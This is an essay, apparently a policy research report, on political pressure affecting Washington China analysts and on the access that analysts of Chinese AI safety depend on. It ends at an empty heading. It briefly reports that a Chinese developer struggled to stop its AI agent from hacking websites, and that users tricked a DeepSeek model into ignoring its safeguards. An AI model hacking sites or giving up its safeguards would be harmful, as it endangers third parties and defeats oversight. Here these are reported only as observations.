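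The question also covered colleagues' experiences and did not specify the direction of the pressure. About 75 people described what had happened, and 60 of them had felt pushed to be more hawkish. If the respondents who reported pressure but did not describe it were similar, about 17 per cent of the sample had experienced pressure to be more hawkish, either directly or through a colleague.

### What the lack of an overall effect implies

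The result is evidence against the idea that most Washington analysts privately reject what they say about China. One interviewee guessed that colleagues inflate their hawkishness by about two points out of ten, which would be 0.8 on a five-point scale. But on the "enemy" question, the largest average shift within the confidence interval was 0.5.

But the experiment used a mild form of exposure. Only the researchers could see the names, and the invitations came from a Carter Center address. Cerny and Truex disclose that they are both Democrats and that people associate them with less confrontational views, so respondents had little reason to act tough for them. An analyst who answers honestly in these conditions might still be careful at a congressional hearing or in an interview for a government job.

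The survey would also have missed analysts who keep their position but change how they talk about it, because it recorded positions. In 55 interviews between August 2023 and July 2024, Cerny and Truex found that this was the more common response to pressure. They call it discourse mirroring, which means putting advice in the prevailing language of threat to make it persuasive. One interviewee assured officials and congressional staff that national security came first, then disagreed with them about how to protect it. Another compared this to marriage, where it helps to repeat a spouse's complaint before answering it. Some avoided the words "engagement" and "cooperation" altogether.

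Mirroring misleads readers less than preference falsification does, because analysts who mirror still give their real recommendation. An interviewee who opened by calling China a challenge also believed that it was one. But when many people mirror at once, each may wrongly conclude that the others are hawks, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Cerny and Truex suspect that it exists in Washington, partly because the private answers surprised them. After weighting for party, age and gender, 93 per cent of the anonymous group opposed declaring a new Cold War, and only 28 per cent thought engagement with China had failed. Researchers could test for pluralistic ignorance directly by asking analysts to guess their colleagues' answers and comparing the guesses with the real ones.

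A few cases went beyond wording. One respondent rejected changes suggested by superiors that would have made China look more threatening than the respondent believed it was. Another analyst said a boss had censored a piece for being too critical of current China policy. Cerny and Truex describe such interventions as unusual, and the vast majority of their interviewees felt able to be themselves.

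### Who felt the pressure

Among the least confrontational quarter of respondents, about 34 per cent reported pressure, compared with 16 per cent of the most confrontational quarter. Women, Asian and Black respondents and people in mid-career also reported it more often. In interviews, younger analysts worried about their careers, while people near retirement felt little pressure. A mentor had warned one respondent not to look like a "panda-hugger".

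Chinese American interviewees often said that people questioned their loyalty, and one interviewee had received death threats from members of the public over views on China policy. These analysts' family ties, which Chinese police can exploit, may also arouse suspicion in Washington.

People who hold unpopular views may also call ordinary disagreement "pressure". Some interviewees recalled that China hawks had felt marginalised when free trade was in favour. Even in 2023 a few respondents felt pressure to take a softer line on China. Two feared that criticising China would look racist, and another described an unwritten expectation that people in global development would support cooperation with China on health and climate.

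### Whether Washington has a consensus

In making his charge, Zakaria assumes that a consensus exists. Cerny and Truex found broad agreement that China is a competitor but little agreement on how to respond. In the weighted answers, 34 per cent agreed that the United States must contain China rapidly to stay secure, and 43 per cent disagreed.

*The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a larger pair of surveys that also found division. In December 2022, 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public rated the threat to US interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, on a scale from 0 to 6. Former senior officials' ratings were about 0.8 to 1.1 points higher than those of think-tank researchers, academics and the public, whose averages were close to neutral. Republicans rated the threat higher than Democrats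 did in every group, and self-described East Asia experts rated it lower than other experts did.

Lin and Ralston conclude that people have always overstated the consensus. Their evidence covers only the Belt and Road, though, and an analyst can be unconcerned about Chinese-built ports in Africa but very worried about Taiwan. The gap between officials and researchers also has several possible causes, including access to intelligence, the kind of people governments hire, and pressure to conform.

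They also cite one of the few studies of what think tanks publish. Neil Ketchley and colleagues analysed reports on the Belt and Road in the Middle East and North Africa and found that analysts described it superficially and then asserted that China threatened important US interests. Yet the region had few projects and owed China little. Ketchley and colleagues suggest that analysts were repeating each other's claims in an echo chamber, which would exaggerate the threat even if they all believed what they wrote.

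Eric Sayers of the conservative American Enterprise Institute rejected the charge of groupthink. He told The Wire China that Washington had "a consensus of concern" about China's direction but was still arguing about investment, biotechnology and TikTok. The sociologist David McCourt also thinks "groupthink" is the wrong word, because it describes small groups that suppress doubts to stay united. In *Washington is Suffering from Policy Capture, Not Groupthink, on China*, published in The National Interest, he argues that opponents of engagement won positions of authority, while people who disagreed kept speaking but lost influence. If he is right, Washington's policies don't reliably reflect what its analysts think.

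### Whether China's conduct explains the harder views

Analysts may have become harsher simply because of how China behaved. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, makes this case in *David Shambaugh on the U.S. and China's Love-Hate Cycle* (The Wire China, 2025). He began to doubt engagement in 2010, while working at a state academy in Beijing, because he saw the government become more repressive at home and more assertive abroad, and because foreigners found it harder to work in China. He blames Xi Jinping's policies for ending engagement.

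Shambaugh's doubts began about seven years before Washington abandoned engagement in 2017, so the new policy can't have prompted them. He also formed his harsher view while he had unusually good access. But he is one scholar describing his own change of mind, and his case isn't evidence about people who changed theirs after 2017.

McCourt doubts that Chinese conduct is enough to explain the shift. In *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making*, McCourt (2022) draws on 134 interviews with American China specialists to argue that engagement ended mainly because different people took over policy under President Trump. The newcomers distrusted experts who valued nuance and personal contacts in China, and the two camps competed for prestige and jobs as well as over policy. McCourt accepts that China became more authoritarian, and he later wrote that some hardening was inevitable. The explanations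 are compatible, since worse conduct would have strengthened the critics' case and they could act on it once the government changed.

Trump's second term offers a rough way to separate them. If analysts mainly follow the mood in Washington, they should have softened their views on China when the president did. The Wire China reported that by April 2026 his administration had loosened controls on selling advanced AI chips to China, while Congress was pushing to tighten them. *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks* (Drezner 2026) quotes a Politico report that officials were under orders not to upset the truce with Beijing, so the pressure inside the administration was to be softer on China.

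The officials who favoured a tougher policy don't seem to have changed their minds. *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China* (Political Wire, 2026) excerpts a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the president's advisers were feuding over whether friendlier relations were worth the security risks. The feud suggests that at least the senior ones sincerely hold their views. David Meale, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told Seth (2026), in *Can Trump sustain his detente with China?*, that a "deeply institutionalised Washington consensus on China risk" would resist the president's warmer tone. None of this shows what think-tank analysts now write. Repeating the 2023 survey would help establish that, especially if it included some of the same people.

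### A lost visa and a lost appointment

China can punish an analyst more severely than employers in Washington can. It has detained people, and Cerny and Truex's study reports nothing comparable. An administration is also entitled to appoint people who share its views, while few would defend denying a historian a visa over a book about Tibet. Still, both penalties matter to readers who want an accurate account of China, because either can change what an analyst publishes.

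Pressure from Beijing and pressure from Washington affect different people. An anthropologist who needs to live in a Chinese village can lose a career if denied a visa, and may never want a government post. A think-tank analyst who works from published Chinese documents can manage without visiting China but may have spent years preparing to serve in an administration. For that analyst, the penalty in Washington is probably larger, although nobody has measured both fears in the same people.

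An analyst who is out of favour at one Washington think tank may find another that shares their views, whereas only the Chinese government can issue a Chinese visa. Cerny and Truex found that many people had sorted themselves among think tanks in this way. Funding narrows the choice, because donors want to support people with influence, and one interviewee complained that those who criticise both parties struggle to look influential. Government jobs offer less choice, because there is only one administration at a time. Some interviewees expected their views or past work to rule them out of these jobs, but the study doesn't document anyone losing a particular appointment over an opinion about China.

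Avoiding one penalty can also expose an analyst to the other. Time and friends in China help an analyst understand the country, but the newcomers in McCourt's account distrusted both. An analyst who keeps going to Beijing may therefore feel a need to sound tough at home, while one whom China has banned gains some protection from being called soft.

Beijing reliably dislikes criticism, while Washington's preferences can change within a few years. An analyst who took a harder line in 2023 to improve the chance of a government job might have found by 2026 that the White House wanted people who would not upset the truce.

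## What access analysts of Chinese AI depend on, and what pressure they have met

Few analysts write about Chinese AI policy. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours guessed in *China-related AI safety and governance* that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than a tenth of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The charity called these figures rough, and they date from about 2021. If they are roughly right, Chinese officials could keep track of nearly all the analysts who write about Chinese AI policy, and an analyst who lost a few good contacts would struggle to replace them.

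### What the work needs

Much of the work of analysing Chinese AI needs no permission from Beijing. Chinese ministries post AI rules, draft standards and plans online, and many Chinese computer scientists publish in English. Companies such as DeepSeek release the trained weights of their models, so an analyst in London can download a model and test which topics produce refusals.

Databases hold much of what ministries don't post. East View's *China Research Spotlight AI* puts the AI material in CNKI, the academic database, at nearly 167,000 journal articles, 27,000 theses and 37,000 Chinese patents. East View distributes CNKI abroad, so it has reason to stress its value, but no other single collection of research published in Chinese comes close. Procurement notices show what the army and the police are buying.

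Documents show what a company must do but reveal much less about what its staff actually do. To learn about staff practice, analysts interview scientists and officials, visit laboratories, and go to the World AI Conference, a yearly event in Shanghai where Chinese officials and company heads meet foreign guests.

Analysts differ a lot in how much of this they need. From least to most dependent on Chinese permission, they are roughly:

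- People who take chips apart or test models. They buy a phone or download a file, and China can't easily stop them.
- Translators and readers of published policy, who need Chinese websites to stay open to foreign visitors.
- Researchers who count papers, patents or contracts. They need databases in bulk, usually under a contract that a Chinese supplier can decline to renew.
- Think-tank staff and newsletter writers who make trips. They could write without travelling, but they would then have the same documents as everybody else.
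- Consultants with clients in China, and people who organise dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Without visas and Chinese partners they have little work to do.
- Organisations with staff in Beijing, such as the AI safety group Concordia AI, whose employees live under Chinese law.

### The database restrictions of 2023

The clearest case of pressure affected quantitative analysts. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told Chinese data companies to restrict foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. In May The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people who had consulted Chinese authorities, reported that American think-tank research had helped to prompt the restrictions. Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote the article at length in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT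 Crime*.

According to those sources, the work that alarmed officials came from two Washington organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It included:

- *Silicon Twist*, a CSET policy brief of June 2022 by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu. They went through thousands of purchasing records to work out how the Chinese military was getting American-designed AI chips, and described how the US government could cut off the supply.
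- CSET's Chinese Talent Program Tracker, Emily Weinstein's catalogue of Chinese schemes for recruiting scholars and students.
- Elsa Kania's 2019 testimony for CNAS to a congressional commission, which used published documents to set out how each branch of the Chinese military was approaching AI.

Some Chinese officials complained that Washington think tanks were using China's open data to justify hard-line American policies, including tighter limits on technology sales. That fairly describes what the brief *Silicon Twist* recommended, but it doesn't make the findings wrong.

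Neither organisation backed down in public. CSET's spokeswoman, Lynne Weil, told Bloomberg that her colleagues had used CNKI but did not know what had triggered the restrictions. In a statement, CSET called the disruption a loss for people who study China and said "it will not discourage us from doing our work." Scharre (2023), in *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction*, promised that CNAS would carry on "undaunted". A week later he argued in CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that less information raised the risk of miscalculation and conflict.

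In July, Weil's successor, Tessa Baker, told The China Project that CSET's research had continued. She expected that without the lost data, some analysts would rely on hearsay and exaggerate China's technical progress. If she was right, the restrictions would make Western analysts more alarmed about China, presumably the opposite of what Beijing wanted.

It is uncertain how much of this was aimed at think tanks, because the Journal's sources were anonymous and reported other people's reasons. The restrictions also reached far beyond Washington. CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China, and even the University of Hong Kong was affected. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), from the Council on East Asian Libraries and also signed by librarians in Europe and Britain, describes a general suspension from 1 April that included patents. Regulators had begun reviewing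 data exports the previous September, and a separate competition investigation into CNKI had been running since May 2022. Some tightening would probably have happened even if CSET had published nothing, but the think-tank reports may have hastened it or drawn officials' attention to procurement records in particular.

Foreign libraries waited longer than Hong Kong for some of the CNKI material. According to HKU Libraries' *Important Notice*, theses and conference papers returned on 1 July 2023, and census data and statistics on 1 April 2024. At the University of California, suspended material began to return only in mid-March 2024, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The suspension never covered journals, although CNKI had removed some articles over copyright. The Hong Kong notice still lists patents as suspended.

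CSET's loss of access lasted longer than that of library readers. Its researchers had included CNKI in their collection of scholarly papers because, as CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains, leaving it out could change counts of AI research. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) maintains that collection. ETO's *Documentation*, current in October 2025, reports that ETO and many other organisations outside China can no longer access the Chinese journal sources they once used. ETO also limits its Research Almanac, a public tool that tracks AI research by topic and country, to work with an English title or abstract, citing Chinese policies.

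This could distort judgments about AI safety even if no analyst is frightened. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese researchers publish 1,000 AI papers in English, 30 of them on safety, and another 1,000 in Chinese, 10 of them on safety. The true share is 2 per cent, but anyone who counts only the English papers gets 3 per cent and overestimates how much Chinese scientists care about safety. If safety work were more common in the Chinese papers, the error would run the other way. Without those papers, ETO can't tell which is the case.

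Both organisations kept publishing about AI. CSET was still updating its research tools in late 2025, and in 2026 Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote about Beijing's draft export controls and what they meant for open-weight models, which anyone can download. This doesn't show whether anyone at either organisation has since dropped a project because the records were too hard to get.

Other researchers also told The China Project that they would not hold back. Straton Papagianneas, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University who works on technology and governance in China, said he would not compromise his work for fear of losing access. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group thought that if data were open, researchers should use them. But both spoke on the record, and an analyst who did hold back would be unlikely to admit it to a reporter under their own name.

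Irene Zhang pointed out that removing records from the open web hurts everybody, whereas a data supplier can choose whose contracts not to renew. In theory, the supplier could offer the data back to a think tank that agreed to study something else, but Zhang doubted that Western institutions would take such a deal.

### TechInsights

In October 2025 China's commerce ministry publicly put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes apart electronics, including Chinese AI chips, to see how they work, on its "unreliable entity" list, which bars it from doing business with anyone in China. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) describes how the firm has helped since 2023 to uncover Huawei's technology and its reliance on foreign parts. TechInsights had helped show that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite American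 sanctions, which left TSMC facing a possible $1 billion fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech*.

The ministry listed several other companies the same day, including drone suppliers, and gave one set of reasons for the whole group, among them military cooperation with Taiwan. The connection with Huawei is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

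Two months later, TechInsights published an analysis that called the processor in Huawei's newest phone the most advanced chip yet manufactured in China (Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025)). The work required a phone, which is easy to buy. The listing could have done more damage to a research firm that earned much of its money from Chinese clients.

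In both cases China acted against whole organisations, and publicly enough for journalists to notice. Pressure on an individual AI analyst, such as a visa that never arrives, would be much harder to see.

### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). The requirement would make it harder for some of the people AI analysts want to talk with to leave China. Bloomberg cited unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

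A second Bloomberg report, on 28 September, said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. In its summary of the report, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk stresses that the rule is not a complete travel ban and that it's unclear whether it covers every restricted person's family. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg's sources expected the list of restricted people to grow.

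Chinese investment rules in force since 1 July restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, China has also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger its technological security (BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026)).

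Under one of the September rules, foreigners who make false statements in a visa application can face an entry ban of one to five years. An analyst who applied as a tourist and then interviewed engineers might be at risk, though the rule is too new for anyone to know how officials will use it.

The travel limits could make analysts more dependent on visits to China, though they seem intended to protect technology and nothing in the reporting suggests that officials were thinking about foreign analysts. Suppose an analyst has 20 contacts in Chinese AI companies and used to see 12 of them at conferences abroad. A refused visa would have cut the analyst off from the other 8. If only 3 can now travel, a refused visa would cut the analyst off from 17. The visa would be about twice as valuable, and the analyst would have more reason to protect it.

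The 3 who still travel won't be a random sample either, since an agency has approved each trip. They may be the most trusted, or just the ones who know least about the companies' secrets. They may also say less over dinner in Singapore than they would have in 2025, because they risk losing approval for their next trip, and now perhaps for a family holiday. An analyst who likes them may publish less of what they do say.

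Analysts can still get around some of these restrictions by calling people, reading their papers and visiting them in China. It is also unclear how many of the scientists who attend international meetings on AI safety need approval, since many work at universities and the 2026 reports concern private companies, though Bloomberg mentioned older limits on some top academics.

### What visitors saw in 2026

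Western AI specialists could still get into China's leading laboratories this year. In May, Alex Colville, then a researcher at the China Media Project, spent nine days with a group of American and British experts visiting DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud, the robot maker Unitree and others. In *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published by Lingua Sinica, he warns readers that everyone he met was doing their best to make a good impression. This warning is close to an informal access-and-constraint statement, and it would be useful if more visitors wrote one.

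Colville mentions no conditions on what the visitors could publish, but the arrangements limited what they could learn. They usually met only a few people at each company. Some meetings took place in formal conference rooms, which he thought were the wrong places for sensitive questions. He got few firm answers about how closely the internet regulator supervises the laboratories, and heard only in a late-night conversation that the regulator was leaving the laboratories fairly free for now.

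He also realized that the visitors were useful to their hosts. The Beijing News, a state-run paper, presented the trip as proof to foreign experts that China could innovate. It quoted an unnamed source who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

Even so, the visitors heard some unflattering remarks. Technicians at Moonshot told them that AI safety research was "overrated" and that the company had too little computing power to spend time on the dangers of superintelligence. A developer at another company said the main difficulty was stopping its AI agent from hacking websites. These remarks made Colville wonder whether the senior university scientists who warn about advanced AI speak for the companies building it. Access gave him a reason for doubt that he couldn't have found in official documents.

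A well-known policy expert, who was more careful, told the group in a conference room that Chinese safety researchers worried about ordinary individuals being able to push frontier models forward. When Colville asked whether open-source AI was therefore a concern, the expert paused, said no, and gave the official line about helping poorer countries develop. An analyst who had heard only the official line would not have known about the researchers' worry.

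*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of July's World AI Conference by several specialists from the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, who attended. Much of what they learned came from closed-door meetings and conversations with people they don't name. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found that laboratories gave little thought to losing control of AI. Paul Triolo, who spoke on a panel, was struck by how quickly China's institutions for testing models were maturing and thought foreigners should now take its safety community seriously. Both could be right, since a regulator's adviser and a laboratory director see different parts of the system, but readers who saw only one account would get a rather different picture of China depending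 on which one it was.

The hosts also made requests of Graylin, most often that Washington take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. This may be true, but companies that want chips would say so even if it were not.

On one question, newspaper reports were a better guide than what Graylin's contacts told him in Shanghai. Laboratory leaders said they faced no government pressure to stop releasing their models' weights, although Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that officials were considering limits on exporting advanced models. Graylin pointed out the conflict himself and suggested that the leaders might not have been told. Beijing has since announced the draft export controls that Chilukuri wrote about.

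Access has become easier for people whose nationality lets them enter China without a visa. Artificial Inquiry's *No More Blue Skies* describes a four-day visa-free trip to Beijing in May by a writer on AI who used to live there. The writer recalls always worrying, when applying for a visa, about being refused for some arbitrary reason, and on this trip could not relax until past immigration. Visa-free travelers skip the application, but an airport officer can still refuse them entry. The writer also uses a separate phone for China, partly for security. Both the worry and the phone fit Link's account of people who adjust to a danger that may never appear, although a separate phone is also a sensible precaution.

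### Security clearances

Visiting China may hurt an AI analyst's job prospects at home. 80,000 Hours warns that a background in China, and possibly even a single visit, could exclude people from some Western government jobs. It also cites Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, who suggested that spending a lot of time in China or staying in close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance. Anyone who has worked for a Chinese company under American trade restrictions, such as Huawei or Z.ai, may face extra difficulty.

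The charity heard the warning about visits only second-hand, and it says it is unsure how much harm time in China does to a career. It points out that the Boren Awards, which pay for future federal employees to study languages abroad, list China among their preferred destinations. Working for a foreign news organisation in China probably does less harm than working for a body tied to the Chinese state.

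Toner's warning is awkward for this field, because close contact with Chinese nationals is a large part of the job. A 25-year-old who wants to advise the White House on AI has a reason to avoid travelling to China and rely on documents, while one who has given up on working in government can go to Shanghai every July. In time, the people with the best contacts in China may be the ones American officials are least able to hire, leaving government with advisers who know Chinese laboratories mainly from documents. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. The charity adds that Chinese people considering becoming China analysts at American think tanks should think carefully about the political climate.

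### A subject that Beijing promotes

Evidence about scholars of Xinjiang or Tibet may not carry over to analysts of AI safety. Beijing wants foreigners to discuss AI safety, so they don't need courage to tell a Shanghai audience that advanced AI is dangerous. Xi Jinping talked about keeping AI under control in his first opening speech at the World AI Conference, in 2026. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". China has also founded an intergovernmental AI organisation with 28 other countries and based it in Shanghai.

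If Beijing does put pressure on AI analysts, it is more likely to be over military AI, surveillance, censorship, how Chinese companies get restricted chips, or what the leaders really want than over AI safety. The known cases fit this, since none was about safety. *Silicon Twist* dealt with the army's chips, Kania with military AI, and TechInsights with Huawei's suppliers. The talent tracker covered the recruitment of scientists to serve the state's goals.

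That is only partly reassuring, because the safe and sensitive subjects are hard to separate. An analyst who argues the sceptical reading, that talk of safety mainly serves other ends, has to write about censorship and the leaders' motives. An analyst who takes the engagement-oriented reading can make most of the case from speeches, scientific papers and conference panels that Chinese institutions readily supply. The sceptical reading is therefore riskier to argue, even though the topic as a whole is welcome.

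Military AI raises a similar difficulty. Whether China would honour an agreement on dangerous uses of AI depends partly on what its army is building, and officials reportedly objected to American research on that subject. An analyst could leave the army out of a paper on Chinese AI safety without writing anything false, and many would do so simply because it isn't their field. The paper would still make cooperation look easier than it is if the missing evidence was discouraging, or harder if it showed that the army was cautious.

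Because AI is a welcome subject, rewards may matter more than threats. Chinese institutions can offer a place on a panel, a laboratory tour or a seat at a closed meeting, and they needn't explain why they didn't invite someone else. Stone Fish's anonymous official described using visas this way. Still, Chinese hosts also have other reasons to invite people. The technicians Colville met were most eager to talk to the visitors who knew most about building models, and a laboratory that wants foreign customers gains little from guests who lack credibility at home.

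## Whether published judgments on Chinese AI safety look softened

Nobody can read fear off a page, but softened writing should differ from candid writing in ways that readers can check. If analysts who need access to China were protecting it when they wrote about Chinese AI safety, their work should differ from that of less dependent analysts in three ways:

- They would leave out public facts that reflect badly on China.
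- They would explain Chinese behaviour generously, for example by crediting worry about AI where a wish for prestige or profit would fit as well.
- They would say little about political control, meaning the censorship and surveillance that Chinese AI policy also serves.

The fairest comparison is between writers who discuss the same event but have different amounts to lose. Concordia AI, the safety group with staff in Beijing, has the most to lose. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington could work from documents alone, but its China AI Initiative also advertises fieldwork. Alex Colville, who in 2025 worked for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, needed less access because he drew on published standards and chatbots that anyone can use. These few texts can't show how common softening is, and some of them attracted attention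 because a critic disagreed with them.

### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the pledge. The companies promised to red-team their own models (attack them to find dangers) and to be open about what the models could and couldn't do.

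In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Carnegie fellow Scott Singer compared the text with the commitments that a mostly Western group of companies had made at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Some of the wording was identical. Singer concluded that leading developers in both countries had quietly reached "a surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards.

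He was open about bad news. The companies in Seoul had promised to set red lines, or levels of danger at which they would act, and he told readers that the Chinese pledge focused on other things. He also noted that only one Chinese company had signed in Seoul, and that users had easily tricked an earlier DeepSeek model into ignoring its safeguards.

He was kinder about motives, suggesting that red lines were missing because China wanted AI to help its economy and didn't want to seem to over-regulate it. Another possibility is that the companies didn't want to promise anything that might stop them from releasing a model.

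He said nothing about political control. He mentioned that an earlier pledge by the same alliance had led to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and he took this as a sign that the new pledge might also become law. But he didn't add that those rules were largely about controlling information.

Colville centred his July 2025 reply for the China Media Project on that omission. In March, China's internet regulator had released standards for AI safety that list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. One set of sample questions, sold as a supplement to the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards, so Colville thought they probably understood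 "safety" in the pledge the same way, with the Party's political security first. He also asked chatbots from three Chinese companies about politically sensitive subjects and found that their answers tended to follow the official line.

Singer's readers needed to know this, because companies that use one word for both censorship and bioweapons can sign a safety pledge without meaning what a foreigner would mean. The number ten is limited evidence, though, because no company can legally launch a model in China until the regulator approves it. Any large developer therefore has a reason to help write the tests, whether or not it also worries about catastrophe. A censored chatbot shows that its maker obeys the law, but the same company may also test for biological risks.

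The final standards also appeared two months after Singer's article, so he couldn't have cited them. But a version had been in preparation since February 2024, and he could have mentioned censorship without citing it.

### Whether the silence extends to other work

Singer discusses the subject elsewhere, which an author avoiding it out of fear would be unlikely to do. About two weeks before Colville's reply, Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, wrote that the Party had made content control "the paramount priority" in its approach to AI between 2020 and 2022. They described the spread of AI-powered surveillance, the regulator's audits of how models answer political questions, and reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. They also wrote that when China feels technologically strong, it reasserts control through "heavy-handed ideological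 measures."

Besides visas, Singer and Matt Sheehan had colleagues in China to consider when they published this. Colville points out that the two Carnegie researchers had co-written a paper on international AI safety with two scientists who worked on the regulator's standards. Worry about embarrassing those scientists would have been a reason not to criticise the standards, yet Singer and Sheehan criticised the whole system of rules that produced them.

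An article on AI safety that omits political control is only weak evidence that its author softens judgments on China, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that an author softens, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that softeners leave political control out of 80 per cent of their articles on AI safety, and that other authors leave it out of 60 per cent because the subject is technical. One article that omits it multiplies the odds by 80/60, which makes them 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. The reader then finds a long paper on political control by the same author, which 20 per cent of softeners and 60 per cent of other authors would write. That multiplies the odds by 20/60, which makes them 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, so the reader should end up less suspicious than before reading either piece.

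The remaining disagreement between Colville and the Carnegie researchers is about China. Colville thinks political control always comes first, while Singer and Sheehan think its importance rises and falls. For example, in April 2023 the regulator drafted a rule requiring all of a model's training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and the final version three months later was milder. At the time, China was behind in AI and its economy was weak. By 2025 its models were strong but its economy was not, and Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know whether the strength of the models or the weakness of the economy would matter more.

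Sheehan's 2024 article also contains a checkable argument against Colville's view. Sheehan was confident that the Party leaders' July 2024 call for oversight of AI safety did not refer to what chatbots say, because the document deals with generated content in a separate section. That argument doesn't extend to the companies' pledge, which has different authors. Sheehan also remarked that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research compared with their American counterparts, so he was not simply being kind.

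### China's counterpart to a safety institute

A group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, on the sidelines of a summit in Paris. They described it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up to test advanced models. It is a network of existing organizations, with its address at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

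*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media articles and Party documents. The main text doesn't identify its interviewees or explain how they were chosen, so readers can't tell whether most of them supported the association. An access-and-constraint statement would have helped readers judge this.

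This matters most for the paper's most favorable judgment, that leading members "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks. Interviews with those members or their friends would tend to produce such a judgment, but much of the evidence for it is public. Andrew Yao, the association's best-known scientist, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing about AI. He and several colleagues have repeated the warning for years, in China as well as abroad, which makes it less likely to be a performance for foreigners.

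Singer and colleagues were less generous about the state. They thought that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, which is close to the sceptical reading. They also reported a good deal that the association would probably have preferred to leave out:

- It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.
- It did not test models and had not yet produced any substantive safety policy inside China.
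- Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name has them the other way round.
- One of its member bodies also works with the military industry.
- The quality of the safety tests that some members had carried out was unclear.

The mention of the military connection suggests that the judgment was not softened, because an analyst could easily have described the association without it. Karson Elmgren, the second author, had co-written *Silicon Twist*, the brief on military chips that reportedly helped to provoke the database restrictions of 2023. That episode apparently did not deter him from returning to the subject.

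The paper's language leans towards optimism. Singer and colleagues call the launch "a pivotal moment" and a significant victory for the experts behind it. Their title refers to an institute, but their text describes a network with few of an institute's functions. An official who remembered only the title would overestimate what China had built.

They said the test of their optimism would be whether concrete commitments followed at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. After the conference, their article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* in AI Frontiers reported that Chinese companies had renewed the December pledge with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek was not among them. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. It concluded that CnAISDA had taken "little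 substantive action" on risks of global scale.

The short article for general readers was blunter than the long paper, though Perry Link's stories of scholars who turned down television interviews suggest it should have been more cautious. The comparison isn't perfect because there were new events to report by the time the article was written, but the article did include them.

An outside count supports their harsher conclusion. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, could match published safety results to 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine had results at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models in private. The count also begins almost four years before the pledge, so the overall figure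 can't show whether signing it changed anything.

Harsh findings about Chinese companies needn't lead to a harsh judgment of China in particular. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. The institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one." The grades support that description, though someone who suspected softening might cite it as evidence.

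### The *Nature* article

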